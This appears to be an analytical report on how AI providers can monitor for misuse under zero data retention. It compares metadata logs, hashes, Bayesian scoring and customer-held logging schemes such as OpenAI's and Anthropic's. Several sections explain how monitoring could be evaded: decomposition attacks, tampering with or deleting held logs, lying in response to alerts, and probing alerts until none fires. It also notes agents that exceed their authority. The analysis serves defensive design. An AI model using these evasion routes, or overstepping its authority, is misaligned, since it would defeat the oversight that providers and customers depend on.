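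The checks also create sensitive records. A researcher who chose ZDR to leave as few traces as possible may have to send a passport image to the provider or its contractor. That image still reveals much less than a month of prompts, and it exposes the applicant rather than their patients or clients. But people who work under a pseudonym because a government or criminal group might retaliate may reasonably refuse to identify themselves.

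Foreign applicants face the most uncertainty. Project Glasswing includes organisations from more than 15 countries, yet the first to get Mythos 5 back in June were American. Anthropic also consults the US government on every Specialized Access application, so a European power company may have to satisfy a foreign government before it can use that access to test its own grid. Just Security argues that companies should judge foreign employees mainly on their contacts and conduct, because treating every foreigner as a risk drives away talented people. Judging foreign customers the same way would be fairer, though investigating a company's contacts takes longer than checking where it is registered.

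## How much could be detected from safety metadata alone?

Thieves can still take over a vetted customer's account, and the customer's own staff can still misuse it. To detect either, a provider could keep a line of safety metadata for each request and delete the text. These records are good for detecting stolen keys and networks of linked accounts, but much worse for determining what someone wants from the model. They also reveal more about customers than the word "metadata" suggests.

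### One line per request

Under ZDR, Anthropic already keeps classifier results, and OpenAI keeps account and usage data. The table shows a fuller record for an invented request, in which the hospital's software looks up a patient's medication before the model writes the discharge letter.

| Field | Example | What it can reveal about misuse | What it discloses about the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
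| Account and key | Hospital, key 7 | Which requests belong together | Which team or product uses the model, if each has its own key |
| Time | 02:14 | Sudden bursts; several accounts acting in step | Working hours and deadlines |
| Network address | The hospital's server | A key in use from somewhere new; one person behind several accounts | Rough location, sometimes a home connection |
| Model and token counts | Fable 5.2; 1,900 in, 240 out | Bulk copying of answers; a change in the kind of work | Volume of business and length of documents |
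| Tool calls | "medication_lookup", once | An agent repeating a destructive action | The customer's internal systems |
| Classifier category and score | Drugs, 0.12 | A run of mildly suspicious requests | Roughly what the request was about |

Most of these fields mean little on their own. A request at 02:14 is normal for a hospital whose software runs overnight. But if the same request comes from another country and uses a key the hospital has only ever used from its own server, someone should phone the hospital.

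Unlike the other metadata, the classifier result is computed from the prompt and the answer, so it is a very short summary of the content. The provider could hardly distinguish a vaccine laboratory from a weapons programme without it, since both might send long requests during office hours. But the provider also learns from it that, for example, someone at a hospital asked about drugs.

Metadata can also include content through fields that customers write, such as a tool name like "check_smith_divorce_file". Anthropic warns hospitals not to put patient information in their schemas, the templates that set the format of an answer, because it caches them separately from messages and without the same protections. OpenAI counts such schemas as system data. A strict design would replace customers' tool names with a short standard list, such as "read file", "send email" and "delete", and would never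 store what the agent sent to the tool.

### Hashes and embeddings

A provider could also store a hash of each prompt, which is a short code computed from the text that can't be turned back into it. Identical prompts always have the same hash, so if forty new accounts sent the same long instruction, the provider could link them without anyone reading it. But changing even one character produces a completely different hash. An attacker can therefore avoid a match by adding a space, and someone who tries hundreds of variations of a failed request would leave hundreds of unrelated hashes.

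Anyone who holds a hash can also test guesses against it. If a prompt contained only a ten-digit patient number, a computer could hash all ten billion possibilities and quickly find the right one. Whole discharge letters vary far too much to guess. Mixing a secret key into the calculation stops outsiders from testing guesses, but not the provider, which has the key.

Anthropic's *Cache diagnostics* describes a debugging feature that detects changes between requests without keeping their text. When a developer turns it on, Anthropic briefly stores hashes and estimated token counts for one request and compares them with those of the next. It can then report whether the model, the standing instructions, the list of tools or the earlier messages changed. Anthropic allows this under zero data retention and says it uses this data for nothing else.

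Customers may have less protection for hashes than for prompts. As of March 2026, Google Cloud's *Prompt caching* classed the hashes of cached Claude prompts as "Service Data" rather than "Customer Data", so Google's additional protections for customer data did not apply. Google said it didn't use the hashes for any other purpose. A bank that negotiated strict terms for its "customer data" should check whether those terms would cover a safety log of hashes.

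An embedding is a list of numbers that represents what a text means, so similar texts get similar numbers. Storing embeddings would let a provider catch reworded requests that hashes miss. But in 2023 John Morris and colleagues showed that someone who can query the embedding model can often turn the numbers back into text. They recovered 92% of 32-token passages word for word and extracted full names from embedded clinical notes. Embeddings therefore count as content, and a metadata-only record should leave them out.

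### Adding up weak suspicions

Per-request classifiers block requests that score above some threshold. If the scores were stored, a long run of them just below the threshold might indicate misuse even if no single score does.

Suppose the odds that an account belongs to a misuser are 1 to 100,000. It then sends a request that gets a middling score, and misusers get such scores 1.5 times as often as honest customers do. That figure is called the likelihood ratio. Under Bayes' rule, each request of this kind multiplies the odds by 1.5:

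odds after *n* requests = (1 ÷ 100,000) × 1.5ⁿ

probability = odds ÷ (1 + odds)

Twenty such requests multiply the odds that the account is guilty by 1.5²⁰, or about 3,325, which brings them to 0.033, a probability of about 3%. Thirty multiply the odds by 1.5³⁰, or about 192,000, which brings them to 1.92, a probability of about 66%, even though no reviewer would have acted on any one of the requests.

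This works only if each request adds independent evidence. Suppose the hospital writes its letters from a template that includes a warning about opioid overdose, and that warning raises the score. Thirty of these letters provide only one piece of evidence, but the formula counts it thirty times. Agents cause the same problem when their software resends the whole conversation with each message, because one suspicious paragraph can raise every later score.

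The last column of this table assumes that every five requests contain only one new piece of evidence:

| Requests with a middling score | Probability if all are independent | Probability if every five count as one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.06% | 0.002% |
| 20 | 3% | 0.005% |
| 30 | 66% | 0.01% |
| 40 | 99% | 0.03% |

A provider that wrongly assumed independence would be almost certain of the customer's guilt after 40 requests, even though the evidence supported a probability of about one in 4,000.

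The simple formula also ignores low scores, which count in a customer's favour. Suppose misusers get middling scores on 30% of their requests and honest customers on 20%, which gives the ratio of 1.5. Misusers then get low scores on 70% and honest customers on 80%, so each low score multiplies the odds of misuse by 0.875. A typical misuser would have to send about 400 requests, rather than 29, to bring the odds to even. A provider that saved only the suspicious lines to protect privacy would lose this evidence of honest use, but it could avoid that by keeping a daily count of low scores.

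A thief who sends ten requests a day through the hospital's account would also go unnoticed among its 500 letters. It makes sense to keep a separate total for each key and network address, so that the letters don't dilute the thief's score.

Decomposition attacks, which split a harmful task into harmless-looking requests, can still defeat the method. If the classifier scores each of these requests the same as an honest customer's, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the odds stay at 1 to 100,000 no matter how many requests the provider counts.

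### Linked accounts and stolen keys

The largest published detection that relied heavily on metadata concerns distillation, the training of a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That is an average of roughly 700 exchanges per account, which would be normal for a business.

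Anthropic traced the accounts to the companies through network addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors. DeepSeek's accounts sent synchronised traffic and shared payment methods. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. A provider could see all of this from timestamps, accounts, model names and payment records.

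However, Anthropic also noticed that the structure and focus of the prompts differed from normal use, and it built classifiers to detect attempts to extract Claude's step-by-step reasoning. One typical prompt asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst, a request that became suspicious only when variations arrived tens of thousands of times. With metadata alone, Anthropic could probably have found the networks and banned them for fraud, but it would have had to guess their purpose. It would also have struggled to tell apart the customers of one reseller, which ran more than 20,000 accounts and mixed distillation with unrelated requests.

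Stolen keys can be easier to detect. *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills* (Shivam, 2026) reports a case from the security company CrowdStrike in which attackers made nearly 200,000 API requests in two minutes. The hospital would need 400 days to send that many letters. *AI Token Jacking* (Smith) describes another case, from the security researchers at Unit 42, in which unauthorised use cost nearly $1 million before the victim contained it. A provider that charges by the token has the usage data it needs to notice such activity, with or without ZDR. The size of the bill in the second case suggests that nobody was monitoring that data closely enough.

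A thief who sends only a few requests an hour wouldn't cause a spike in traffic. A new network address might still reveal the theft, unless the thief has also broken into the hospital's network and sends the requests from there. Anthropic says stolen credentials are difficult to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour, but it doesn't say how much of that monitoring requires access to the text.

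Metadata has a lasting advantage over text because attackers can now reword text with almost no effort. *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (2026) uses data about each account for this reason, since that data remains useful when a bot's operator rewrites the posts. The paper cites an experiment in which AI-written phishing messages got past corporate filters 99% of the time. An attacker can reword a prompt in a second, but making 1,000 accounts look unrelated requires finding separate payment methods and network addresses for them.

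### How much a detector loses without the text

*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) compared detectors that could read the text with detectors that couldn't. The main test used recordings of AI agents working with tools such as calendars and databases. Nothing was wrong in 605 of the sessions, while in another 3,797 an attacker had tampered with what the agent sent to a tool, what the tool sent back, or both.

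One detector, given only the name of each tool, a hash of what the agent sent and the length of the reply, had an AUC of 0.64, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The same kind of detector reached 0.917 with embeddings of the text instead, and a simpler method using those embeddings reached 0.975.

The metadata detector had scored far higher, with an AUC of 0.898, in an easier version of the test that used the same tasks it had seen during training. It had learned which tools went with which task, but that knowledge was useless on unfamiliar tasks. A provider could overestimate its own detector in the same way after training it on last month's attackers, because the detector could learn which tools they favoured and then miss the next group.

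This was a hard test for metadata because the attackers mostly changed the values inside tool calls, not the pattern of calls, and the detector had no data on times, accounts or network addresses. Zavrak's result is therefore weak evidence about how well metadata would reveal linked accounts or stolen keys. It is more relevant to the malicious bank analyst, since she uses her own key from the bank's network during working hours and only her words would look unusual.

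Safety metadata might show that an agent has exceeded its authority, depending on what the agent did. If it deletes hundreds of jobs, the record will contain hundreds of calls to a delete tool within a few minutes. But an agent that deletes one file its user told it to keep will leave a record that looks just like that of an obedient agent.

If the front company prepares attacks from its first day, the provider has no earlier legitimate use to compare them with, so it has to rely on classifier scores or on links to accounts it has already banned.

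To find the fake clinic, the provider would also need a field with a code for each of the toolmaker's forty customers. It could then see that one clinic requests ten times as many letters as the others. Anthropic's user profiles feature holds data about a customer's own customers. The profiles contain no prompts or answers, but they fall outside ZDR, and Anthropic keeps them until the customer deletes them.

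### When nobody can check the text

If Anthropic had kept only metadata, it couldn't have gone back to review the 133 million contractor exchanges whose biology filters had been off. Even when the classifier works, the provider keeps only the original score and can't recheck earlier requests with a better classifier.

Network addresses and times stay useful longer. If investigators publish the addresses that a criminal group used last month, the provider can search its old records for them and warn the customers whose keys the group stole.

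False alarms are a bigger problem in daily use. Anthropic argues that human review of flags helps by confirming real misuse and clearing honest customers. A reviewer with only metadata can see that an account received thirty middling scores for "drugs", but can't tell whether the user was planning to poison someone or studying for a pharmacology exam. In the worked example, the probability of misuse at that point was 66%, so about one alarm in three would be wrong even if the provider had calculated that probability correctly. That is enough to justify a phone call, but hardly enough to cut off a hospital that needs the model to discharge patients.

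Customers who lose access will want to appeal. In the second half of 2025, Anthropic received 52,000 appeals and overturned 1,700 bans, or about 3% of those appealed. In the following six months, it banned 11.4 million accounts, nearly eight times as many as in the previous half. *Safeguards warnings and appeals* tells banned users that Anthropic's staff can investigate why they lost their account. With metadata alone, the staff could check whether they had added up the scores correctly, but not whether the classifier's scores were right.

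The customer may still have the text. OpenAI's newer monitoring scheme lets customers investigate alerts in their own systems and choose what to share in an appeal, but that scheme analyses stored content. A provider that had kept only metadata would have to trust the hospital to hand over the letters it really sent.

If the provider had stored a hash of each flagged request, it could hash the letter that the hospital produced and check whether the hashes matched. The hospital could put a long random number in every request to stop anyone from guessing the text from the hash. Storing hashes would help honest customers that keep good records, but a guilty ZDR customer could believably say that it had deleted everything.

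### Whether metadata is harmless

Research on telephone records suggests that metadata is less safe to log than providers and customers tend to assume. In 2016, Jonathan Mayer and colleagues at Stanford published a study of call and text records, without content, from 823 volunteers. One volunteer had been in touch with a cardiology group, a pharmacy and a hotline for a heart monitor. The researchers inferred that this person had a heart-rhythm disorder and found support for it in public sources. In 2013, Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues found that four approximate places and times were enough to single out 95% of the 1.5 million people whose phone location data they studied.

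The Court of Justice of the European Union has taken a similar view. In 2014 it struck down a directive that made phone and internet companies keep traffic data about everyone for six months to two years. In 2016 it described such data as "no less sensitive" than the content of communications, and ruled that governments could not order companies to keep all of it to fight crime. It has since allowed exceptions, including for serious threats to national security.

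Those rulings were about laws that made companies keep records on a whole population for the authorities. A safety log would cover business customers who had agreed to it in a contract, and the provider would use it to protect its own service. The rulings therefore don't prohibit such a log, although the GDPR still applies to any data in it that identifies a person.

The telephone comparison is also weak in practice. The heart patient's calls were revealing because of who was at the other end. The hospital's software always contacts the same provider from the same server, whichever patient the letter is about. Its 500 daily requests produce 500 very similar log entries, and nobody could identify a patient from "1,900 tokens at 02:14" without the hospital's own files.

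A freelance programmer has less privacy than an employee of a large organisation, because every log entry on her account is about her. But a provider can sometimes work out which employee of a large organisation is behind a request, which helps detection but reduces privacy. Anthropic used request metadata to trace DeepSeek's fraudulent accounts to specific researchers, and it matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff.

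Metadata can also expose company secrets. If a bank gives each deal team its own API key, two weeks of heavy use at night could suggest that a takeover is close. The classifier category can be more revealing still, and telephone records have no equivalent because phone companies don't classify what callers say. If a log entry for a small psychiatric clinic's key is marked "self-harm" at 15:10, anyone who knows who had the three o'clock appointment has health information about that patient.

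A provider can reduce these risks by storing network addresses apart from classifier results and joining them only after an alarm. The EU court relied on a similar separation in 2024, when it let governments require the general retention of internet addresses to fight ordinary crime. The provider could also record the date of each request but not the time. Nobody could then match the psychiatric clinic's line to the three o'clock appointment, but the provider could no longer detect synchronised traffic of the kind that helped expose DeepSeek's accounts.

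## Can content be monitored without the provider holding it?

A provider that keeps only metadata can't check what anyone wrote. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each introduced a form of customer-held logging, in which the text stays for a set period in storage the customer controls, where the provider's software analyses it. Both companies describe this as compatible with ZDR because the provider keeps no copy. Customer-held logging works well when someone is misusing an honest customer's account, but much less well when the customer is responsible for the misuse, because that customer controls the stored text.

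### Private Safety Processing

OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing (PSP) on 19 August 2026. Suppose the bank uses it for its takeover work. The bank must first set up storage that it controls. When an analyst sends a prompt, the model and the per-request classifiers work as usual. The prompt and answer stay in the bank's storage, where OpenAI's automated system can analyse them together with related exchanges.

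If the system finds a worrying pattern, the bank gets the full alert. OpenAI gets only the category and severity, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account. Its staff can't open the text, even after an alert. The bank investigates the alert and, if it appeals, decides what to show OpenAI.

In August, OpenAI was also developing a version in which OpenAI would store the text, encrypted with keys the customer controls. By late November, its developer guide used the name "ZDR with Private Safety Processing" only for customer-controlled storage. Text stored on OpenAI's own infrastructure comes under Private Retention, and the guide doesn't specify who holds the keys to it. The guide allows staff to review that text if the law requires it, which would require some way to decrypt it.

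Microsoft and Databricks were among the early testers of OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, according to a Bloomberg report cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. The rollout began in September, according to *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026).

OpenAI promised a technical white paper for September, and its developer guide now cites one. Neither the announcement nor the guide specifies how many days the bank must keep the text, which exchanges count as "related", where the scanning software runs, or who writes the records into the bank's storage. The developer guide refers customers to a separate setup guide for further requirements.

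### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) on 1 September and opened a public beta to eligible customers on 23 November. More of its workings are public. For the bank, the process goes roughly like this:

1. The bank creates storage with Amazon or Google and gives the monitoring system permission to read it.
2. After each request, the service writes an encrypted record to that storage and promptly deletes its temporary copy. The record can include the prompt, the answer and the model's reasoning.
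3. Software scans the records for patterns across requests, such as attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons, signs of a stolen key, or an agent going beyond what its user wanted.
4. If it finds one, it creates a "Safety Case" listing the type of harm, the status of the case and the ID numbers of the suspicious transcripts, without their text.
5. The bank's security team reviews those transcripts and reports back to Anthropic.

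Which company runs the scanner depends on where the bank buys Claude. On Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud, the cloud company runs it and the data never leaves that company's environment, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026). Support for Microsoft Foundry is still to come.

Anthropic's September announcement mentioned only flags sent to the customer. In November, Jon Turow, who heads safeguards for its most advanced models, said that Anthropic would also get an alert, but not the related data. Metz's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* reports this and quotes Turow's description of "occasional 15-minute scans", which could mean scans that last 15 minutes or run every 15 minutes. Metz also writes that customers must keep the records for 30 days, while COINTURK's Turkish article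 *Anthropic’ten iki yeni adım* gives a maximum of 28.

The bank's own staff can't read the stored records directly, according to Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026). This stops employees from browsing colleagues' prompts and may also protect Claude's reasoning, which rival developers have tried to copy. But Abdullahi, in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*, says the customer's team reviews the flagged transcripts. If both are right, the bank must either be able to unlock those transcripts or keep a second, readable log of its own, but neither article explains which.

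On Anthropic's own platform, EFS covers requests through the main API for messages. It doesn't automatically cover uploaded files, batch results or sessions of Anthropic-hosted agents, so Exame's readers in regulated industries would still need to check which features their programmers use.

### Whether software access is still access

Customer-managed keys usually work in two layers. The software encrypts each record with a one-off key, then encrypts that key with a master key in the bank's account. To read the record later, the scanner sends a request to the bank's key service to decrypt the one-off key. The bank can log and refuse each request, but the scanner needs standing permission for routine monitoring.

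The main objection to both schemes concerns that permission. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* points out that software the provider wrote has to unlock and read the data, wherever it sits. The provider could change what the software looks for, and a court might order it to.

Supporters can reply that the bank already lets the provider's software read every prompt, since the model couldn't answer otherwise. Keeping staff from reading the prompts also means no reviewer at Anthropic becomes an insider.

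But under plain ZDR, the scanning software can read each prompt only briefly, whereas customer-held logging lets it go back to old prompts. An intruder who hijacked the software could read those old prompts too.

The small size of the signal protects customers to some extent. If a provider used 20 categories and five levels of severity, an alert could take only 100 different values, which is less than seven bits of information and far too little to convey a merger plan. But even one bit can answer a yes-or-no question. If the provider added a category for unannounced takeovers, every alert in that category would reveal a secret. Customers therefore need to know what the software looks for and when that changes. In early September, neither company had published its specific criteria.

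Excluding staff works well for a bank that mainly fears curious or dishonest reviewers, but poorly for a customer that fears what a court could make the provider do. Neither company has said whether someone suing the provider could reach logs held by its customers. In American civil cases, a party must hand over documents in its "possession, custody, or control", and an opponent could argue that standing permission to read a log amounts to control. The bank could at least object, unlike OpenAI's API customers in 2025. But anyone suing the bank itself could also demand the log, which might not have existed under plain ZDR.

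### Confidential computing

Confidential computing already addresses part of this problem. Whoever runs a computer can normally read its memory, but confidential computing uses a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that keeps its memory encrypted so that even the machine's administrators can't read it.

Remote attestation lets an outsider check which program is running in that area. The chip computes a hash of the program as it loads and signs the hash with a key built into the hardware. The bank's key service checks the signature, compares the hash with the version the bank approved, and releases the decryption key only if they match. AI developers can protect their models the same way. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes a setup that decrypts a proprietary model only after the hardware passes attestation.

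Large models run mostly on graphics processors or other accelerators, so the protection has to cover those chips too. *Confidential Inference Paper*, a white paper on Anthropic's website, outlines two approaches. One uses accelerators with built-in protection, and the other connects a protected area on an ordinary processor to the accelerator.

OpenAI couldn't secretly add a search for takeovers to a scanner built like this, because the changed program would have a different hash and the bank's key service wouldn't unlock anything for it.

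A matching hash proves which program is running, but not that the program is harmless. If the provider keeps the code secret, the bank can confirm only that the program hasn't changed. Providers have a reason to keep it secret, because attackers could study published detection rules. An independent auditor could read the code in private and publish the hash of the approved version, but would have to do so again after every update. Tetali, in *Improving Safety with Privacy*, lists software updates, appeals and incidents among the challenges of these systems. Customers must also trust the chip maker, outside network operators and the abuse-monitoring system itself, as *private ai clouds are the future of inference* notes.

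OpenAI says it uses confidential computing in Private Inference, a separate product that keeps prompts and answers encrypted even while the model processes them. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company first presented it on 29 September and began piloting it with a small group of customers on 25 November. According to IT之家's *迈出“全民隐私智能”第一步*, OpenAI hasn't disclosed the technical details, the testers, a launch date or a price.

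OpenAI's announcement and developer guide don't say that the PSP scanner runs in such an environment. Tetali, who leads OpenAI's privacy infrastructure team, argues that the technology can support safety checks, so the company may be moving toward using it for them. Anthropic's announcement of EFS doesn't mention confidential computing, and its white paper is about running models, not scanning customers' logs. Unless a provider offers attestation for its scanner, customers have to trust what the provider says the software does.

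### When the suspect holds the log

Customers control the storage and the keys, so a dishonest customer could interfere in several ways. Anthropic addresses some of these. According to COINTURK, the company may suspend the service if a customer doesn't respond to an alert within seven days, and a customer that removes the scanner's access may lose the Claude API. The table shows how this applies to the fake security consultancy.

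| What the consultancy could do | What would limit it under EFS | What Anthropic would still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the key or the scanner's access | It may lose the API | The text of everything it had already sent |
| Ignore an alert | Possible suspension after seven days | An explanation, and up to a week |
| Delete or alter records | Not stated in the announcement or the coverage of the beta | The missing text |
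| Answer the alert with a lie | Anthropic has its own alert, but no text to compare with the answer | A way to check the story |

A provider could detect deletion without keeping any text. It bills for each request, so it knows how many records there should be. It could also store a hash of each record, which would reveal any change. The hospital produces about 14,000 letters in 28 days, and their hashes, at 32 bytes each, would take up less than half a megabyte.

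Chaining the hashes would save even that space. The provider computes each new hash from the latest record and the hash before it:

*h*ₙ = H(recordₙ, *h*ₙ₋₁)

Here H is the hash function and *h*ₙ is the hash after record *n*. The provider needs to keep only the latest value and one from 28 days earlier as a starting point. The scanner checks the log by recomputing the chain, and the final value won't match if the consultancy has changed or removed a record between those two points. Neither company's announcement mentions such a check. Even if they use one, it could prove only that evidence was missing, and it couldn't recover the text or show who the consultancy had planned to attack.

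The check also assumes the records were genuine when they were saved. Under EFS, the service writes them. If OpenAI lets the consultancy's software write them instead, the consultancy could save harmless text in place of its real prompts, unless OpenAI computes the hash while processing the request.

Lying may be easier than tampering. The consultancy could answer any alert about hacking with its existing cover story, that the client had authorised the work. Anthropic would have only a harm category and some transcript numbers to check that claim against. It could ask for a contract, as it does in its security programme, or for the transcripts. An honest firm would have good reason to cooperate, so a refusal would be some evidence that the claim was false.

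The alert also warns criminals that someone has noticed them. This is why many countries forbid banks to tell customers that they have reported them for suspected money laundering. A patient group could use the alerts to practise, splitting a task into smaller and smaller pieces until no Safety Case appeared. The provider could limit this by acting on a few serious alerts without waiting for an explanation. OpenAI reserves the right to do so, and Anthropic's announcement doesn't rule it out. But the provider would then be cutting off a customer because of a label, and would risk punishing an innocent one, as it would under metadata-only logging. The label should be more reliable than a run of middling scores, though, because it is based on the text itself.

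The design works best against **stolen credentials**. If a thief in another country steals one of the bank's API keys and uses it to prepare break-ins, the requests are recorded in the bank's storage, and the thief can't delete them with the API key alone. The scanner can detect the change from company valuations to network scans. The bank's security team can then quickly find out whether any colleague is doing that work, whereas an Anthropic reviewer with the full text would have to ask the bank. If nobody is, the team can cancel the key.

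Customer review is also reasonable for the malicious analyst at the bank, provided she doesn't control the storage or work on the team that receives the alerts. Banks already separate such duties. A three-person company often can't, because the person who misuses the model may also manage the cloud account. The same precaution for an AI agent that might exceed its authority is to give it no permission to change the log. The alert about the fake clinic would go to the letter-writing tool's maker, which is honest and knows its customers but would need to match the transcript to one of its forty clinics.

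Customer-held logs are also scattered. If the criminals run three consultancies and divide an attack among them, each one's storage contains a third of the plan. The provider can compare alerts, payment details and network addresses across customers. To compare the text, its software would have to read all three stores and combine their contents, which customers may have chosen the scheme to prevent. OpenAI lists coordination across accounts among the risks that led it to build PSP, but doesn't explain in its announcement whether the system can compare different customers' content.

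### Costs and outside checks

Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS. The customer pays its cloud company to store, read, write and move the data, and to manage the keys. Turow expects these fees to be "immaterial" compared with what customers already spend on cloud storage, and a rough calculation supports him. At about four bytes a token, one discharge letter with its summary is about 9 kilobytes, so 28 days of letters and summaries take up roughly 120 megabytes. At a typical price of 2.3 cents per gigabyte a month, storing them would cost less than a cent.

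Coding agents produce far more text because they resend long histories. Suppose a software company has 1,000 programmers whose agents each make 500 requests a day of 100,000 tokens each. The log would hold about 5.6 terabytes and cost around $130 a month to store, before charges for reading and moving it. The company would pay many times that to use the model.

Staff time could cost much more, because the customer has to review the alerts. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* makes this point to security managers. If the bank has 20,000 harmless conversations a day and the scanner wrongly flags 0.1% of them, it gets 20 false alarms, which take a little over three hours to review at ten minutes each. At 4.30%, the rate in the harder of the simulated tests described earlier, it would get 860 false alarms a day and need about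 18 full-time reviewers. A real system's false-alarm rate is probably much lower than that, but neither company's announcement gives one, and the bank can't budget for reviewers without it.

A bank with a round-the-clock security team can easily meet a seven-day deadline, but a small clinic whose only technician is on holiday could miss the email and lose access. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, said of OpenAI's scheme in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that zero data retention moves the work of investigating incidents to the customer. He considered the architecture feasible but thought verifying it would be the hard part.

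Outsiders have verified little so far. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* reported that neither company had published an independent audit of its design as of early September. Help Net Security's and Metz's accounts of the November beta don't mention one. Bridgewater, Salesforce and Stripe evaluated EFS in private testing, and security chiefs from large American banks helped define its requirements. These customers have more reason to check that their data is safe than to test whether a dishonest customer could defeat the monitoring.

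An auditor could test that by opening an account as a made-up company, spreading a simulated attack over several weeks of requests, deleting half the records and answering the alerts with a plausible story. The provider's safety team wouldn't know about the test in advance. The test would show how long the account stayed open and whether anyone noticed the missing records.

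## What happens when one provider requires retention and its rivals do not?

In June 2026, Anthropic began requiring that it or a cloud company store data from its most capable models for 30 days, so that it could monitor them across many requests. OpenAI continued to offer ZDR. By September, Anthropic was letting eligible customers hold the logs themselves instead. The 30-day rule is still the default, and nobody has published good evidence of how much business Anthropic lost because of it, so it would be premature to conclude that competition defeated a safety measure.

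### From June to December 2026

The rule took effect on 9 June, when Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It affected only organisations with a ZDR arrangement, which had to turn retention on to use the new models. Anthropic already stored text from chat app users and from businesses without ZDR.

At first, Bedrock customers had to choose a setting that let AWS share their prompts and answers with Anthropic, the model's developer. AWS explained that Anthropic required human review as well as retention. By November, AWS had relabelled that setting "legacy" and was doing any review itself.

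TechRepublic's *Microsoft Restricts Claude Fable 5 Access Amid AI Safety Review* (2026) reports that within two days of the launch, Microsoft had restricted its own employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers studied the rule. The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft tells employees to avoid Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* describes a narrow restriction, a block in the menu where employees choose a model for GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant. They could still choose other Claude models, which came with ZDR. Meanwhile, Microsoft was offering Fable 5 to its own customers through Foundry. The two positions can be consistent, since each Foundry customer decides whether to accept the rule, but Microsoft was evidently less comfortable accepting it for its own code.

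The ARC Prize Foundation, which measures AI reasoning with puzzles it keeps private, also objected. It requires a ZDR agreement from every provider it tests, because a leaked puzzle can no longer show whether a model is solving something new. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the foundation declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5, but said it would publish results if it could test the model without handing over the questions. Someone seems to have tested the model later, since The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* covers results on one of the foundation's benchmarks.

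In mid-August, Anthropic wrote in a risk report that the rule would be unpopular and would "pose real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)", Axios reported. By then, Microsoft had already held back and customers had complained on social media. Anthropic still called retention essential.

A week later, on 19 August, OpenAI promised to keep offering ZDR and previewed Private Safety Processing. Without naming Anthropic, it said that "some recent frontier-model deployments" had forced customers to let the provider keep sensitive content. OpenAI already had ZDR, although Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* describes this as OpenAI announcing its own version. The promise covered only eligible customers, and OpenAI can still withdraw ZDR from any of them.

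Anthropic announced EFS, its customer-held logging scheme, on 1 September and offered eligible customers ZDR on Fable in the meantime. OpenAI's promise probably didn't prompt Anthropic to start work on EFS, because it came only 13 days earlier, which is too short a time to design such a system with more than 100 customers. Bloomberg had also reported Anthropic's plan the day after OpenAI's post, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*. OpenAI's promise may still have hurried the announcement or persuaded Anthropic to offer ZDR while customers waited.

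### What Anthropic kept

Some journalists reported that Anthropic had abandoned retention altogether. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, calls the September change a reversal. Anthropic encouraged this reading by promising "complete privacy (the same as a zero data retention policy)" in *Made with Fable 5.1*. The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models* more accurately reports that customers still have to store data that Anthropic's systems can monitor, but can store it in their own cloud accounts.

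A Fable customer in December 2026 is in one of three positions:

| Customer | What happens to its prompts and answers |
|---|---|
| No exemption | Anthropic or the cloud company keeps them for 30 days by default |
| Eligible and using EFS | The customer keeps them in its own cloud storage, where automated systems scan them |
| Eligible and using the temporary ZDR option | Nobody keeps them for routine monitoring across requests |

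When Anthropic added Fable 5.2 to the list of Covered Models in November, it applied the same 30-day default. The temporary Bedrock option in the third row, for Fable 5 and 5.1, ends on 31 December 2026. AWS says it will then retain all traffic to those models for up to 30 days. A bank that does not want AWS to hold that text has to set up its own storage by that date or stop using the models.

### How much business the rule cost

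*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* doesn't report how many businesses declined Fable 5. The best public figure comes from Ramp, which issues business credit cards and estimates AI use from the bills of 70,000 companies. According to Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*, these companies spent 8.0% of their money for Anthropic's models on Fable 5 in July and 28.0% on Opus 4.8, which didn't require retention.

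The shares of the ten models Willison lists add up to only 63%, so Fable's share of the spending Ramp could assign to those models was closer to 13%. Ramp's customers may also differ from the companies that cared most about the rule. A large bank, for example, is more likely to buy Claude through a negotiated cloud contract than with a credit card.

Willison thinks the figures support a simpler explanation, that Fable cost too much at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Opus 5, which had no retention rule, took 3.5% of July's spending even though it came out on the 24th. If total spending was the same every day, Opus 5 took about 14% of it during those eight days. But customers often try a new model when it launches, so comparing it with Fable can't separate the effect of retention from that of novelty or price.

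The June suspension may also have affected Ramp's figure. Fable 5 was available throughout July, so no selling days were lost, but companies might have been reluctant to build something important on a model that the government had recently taken away.

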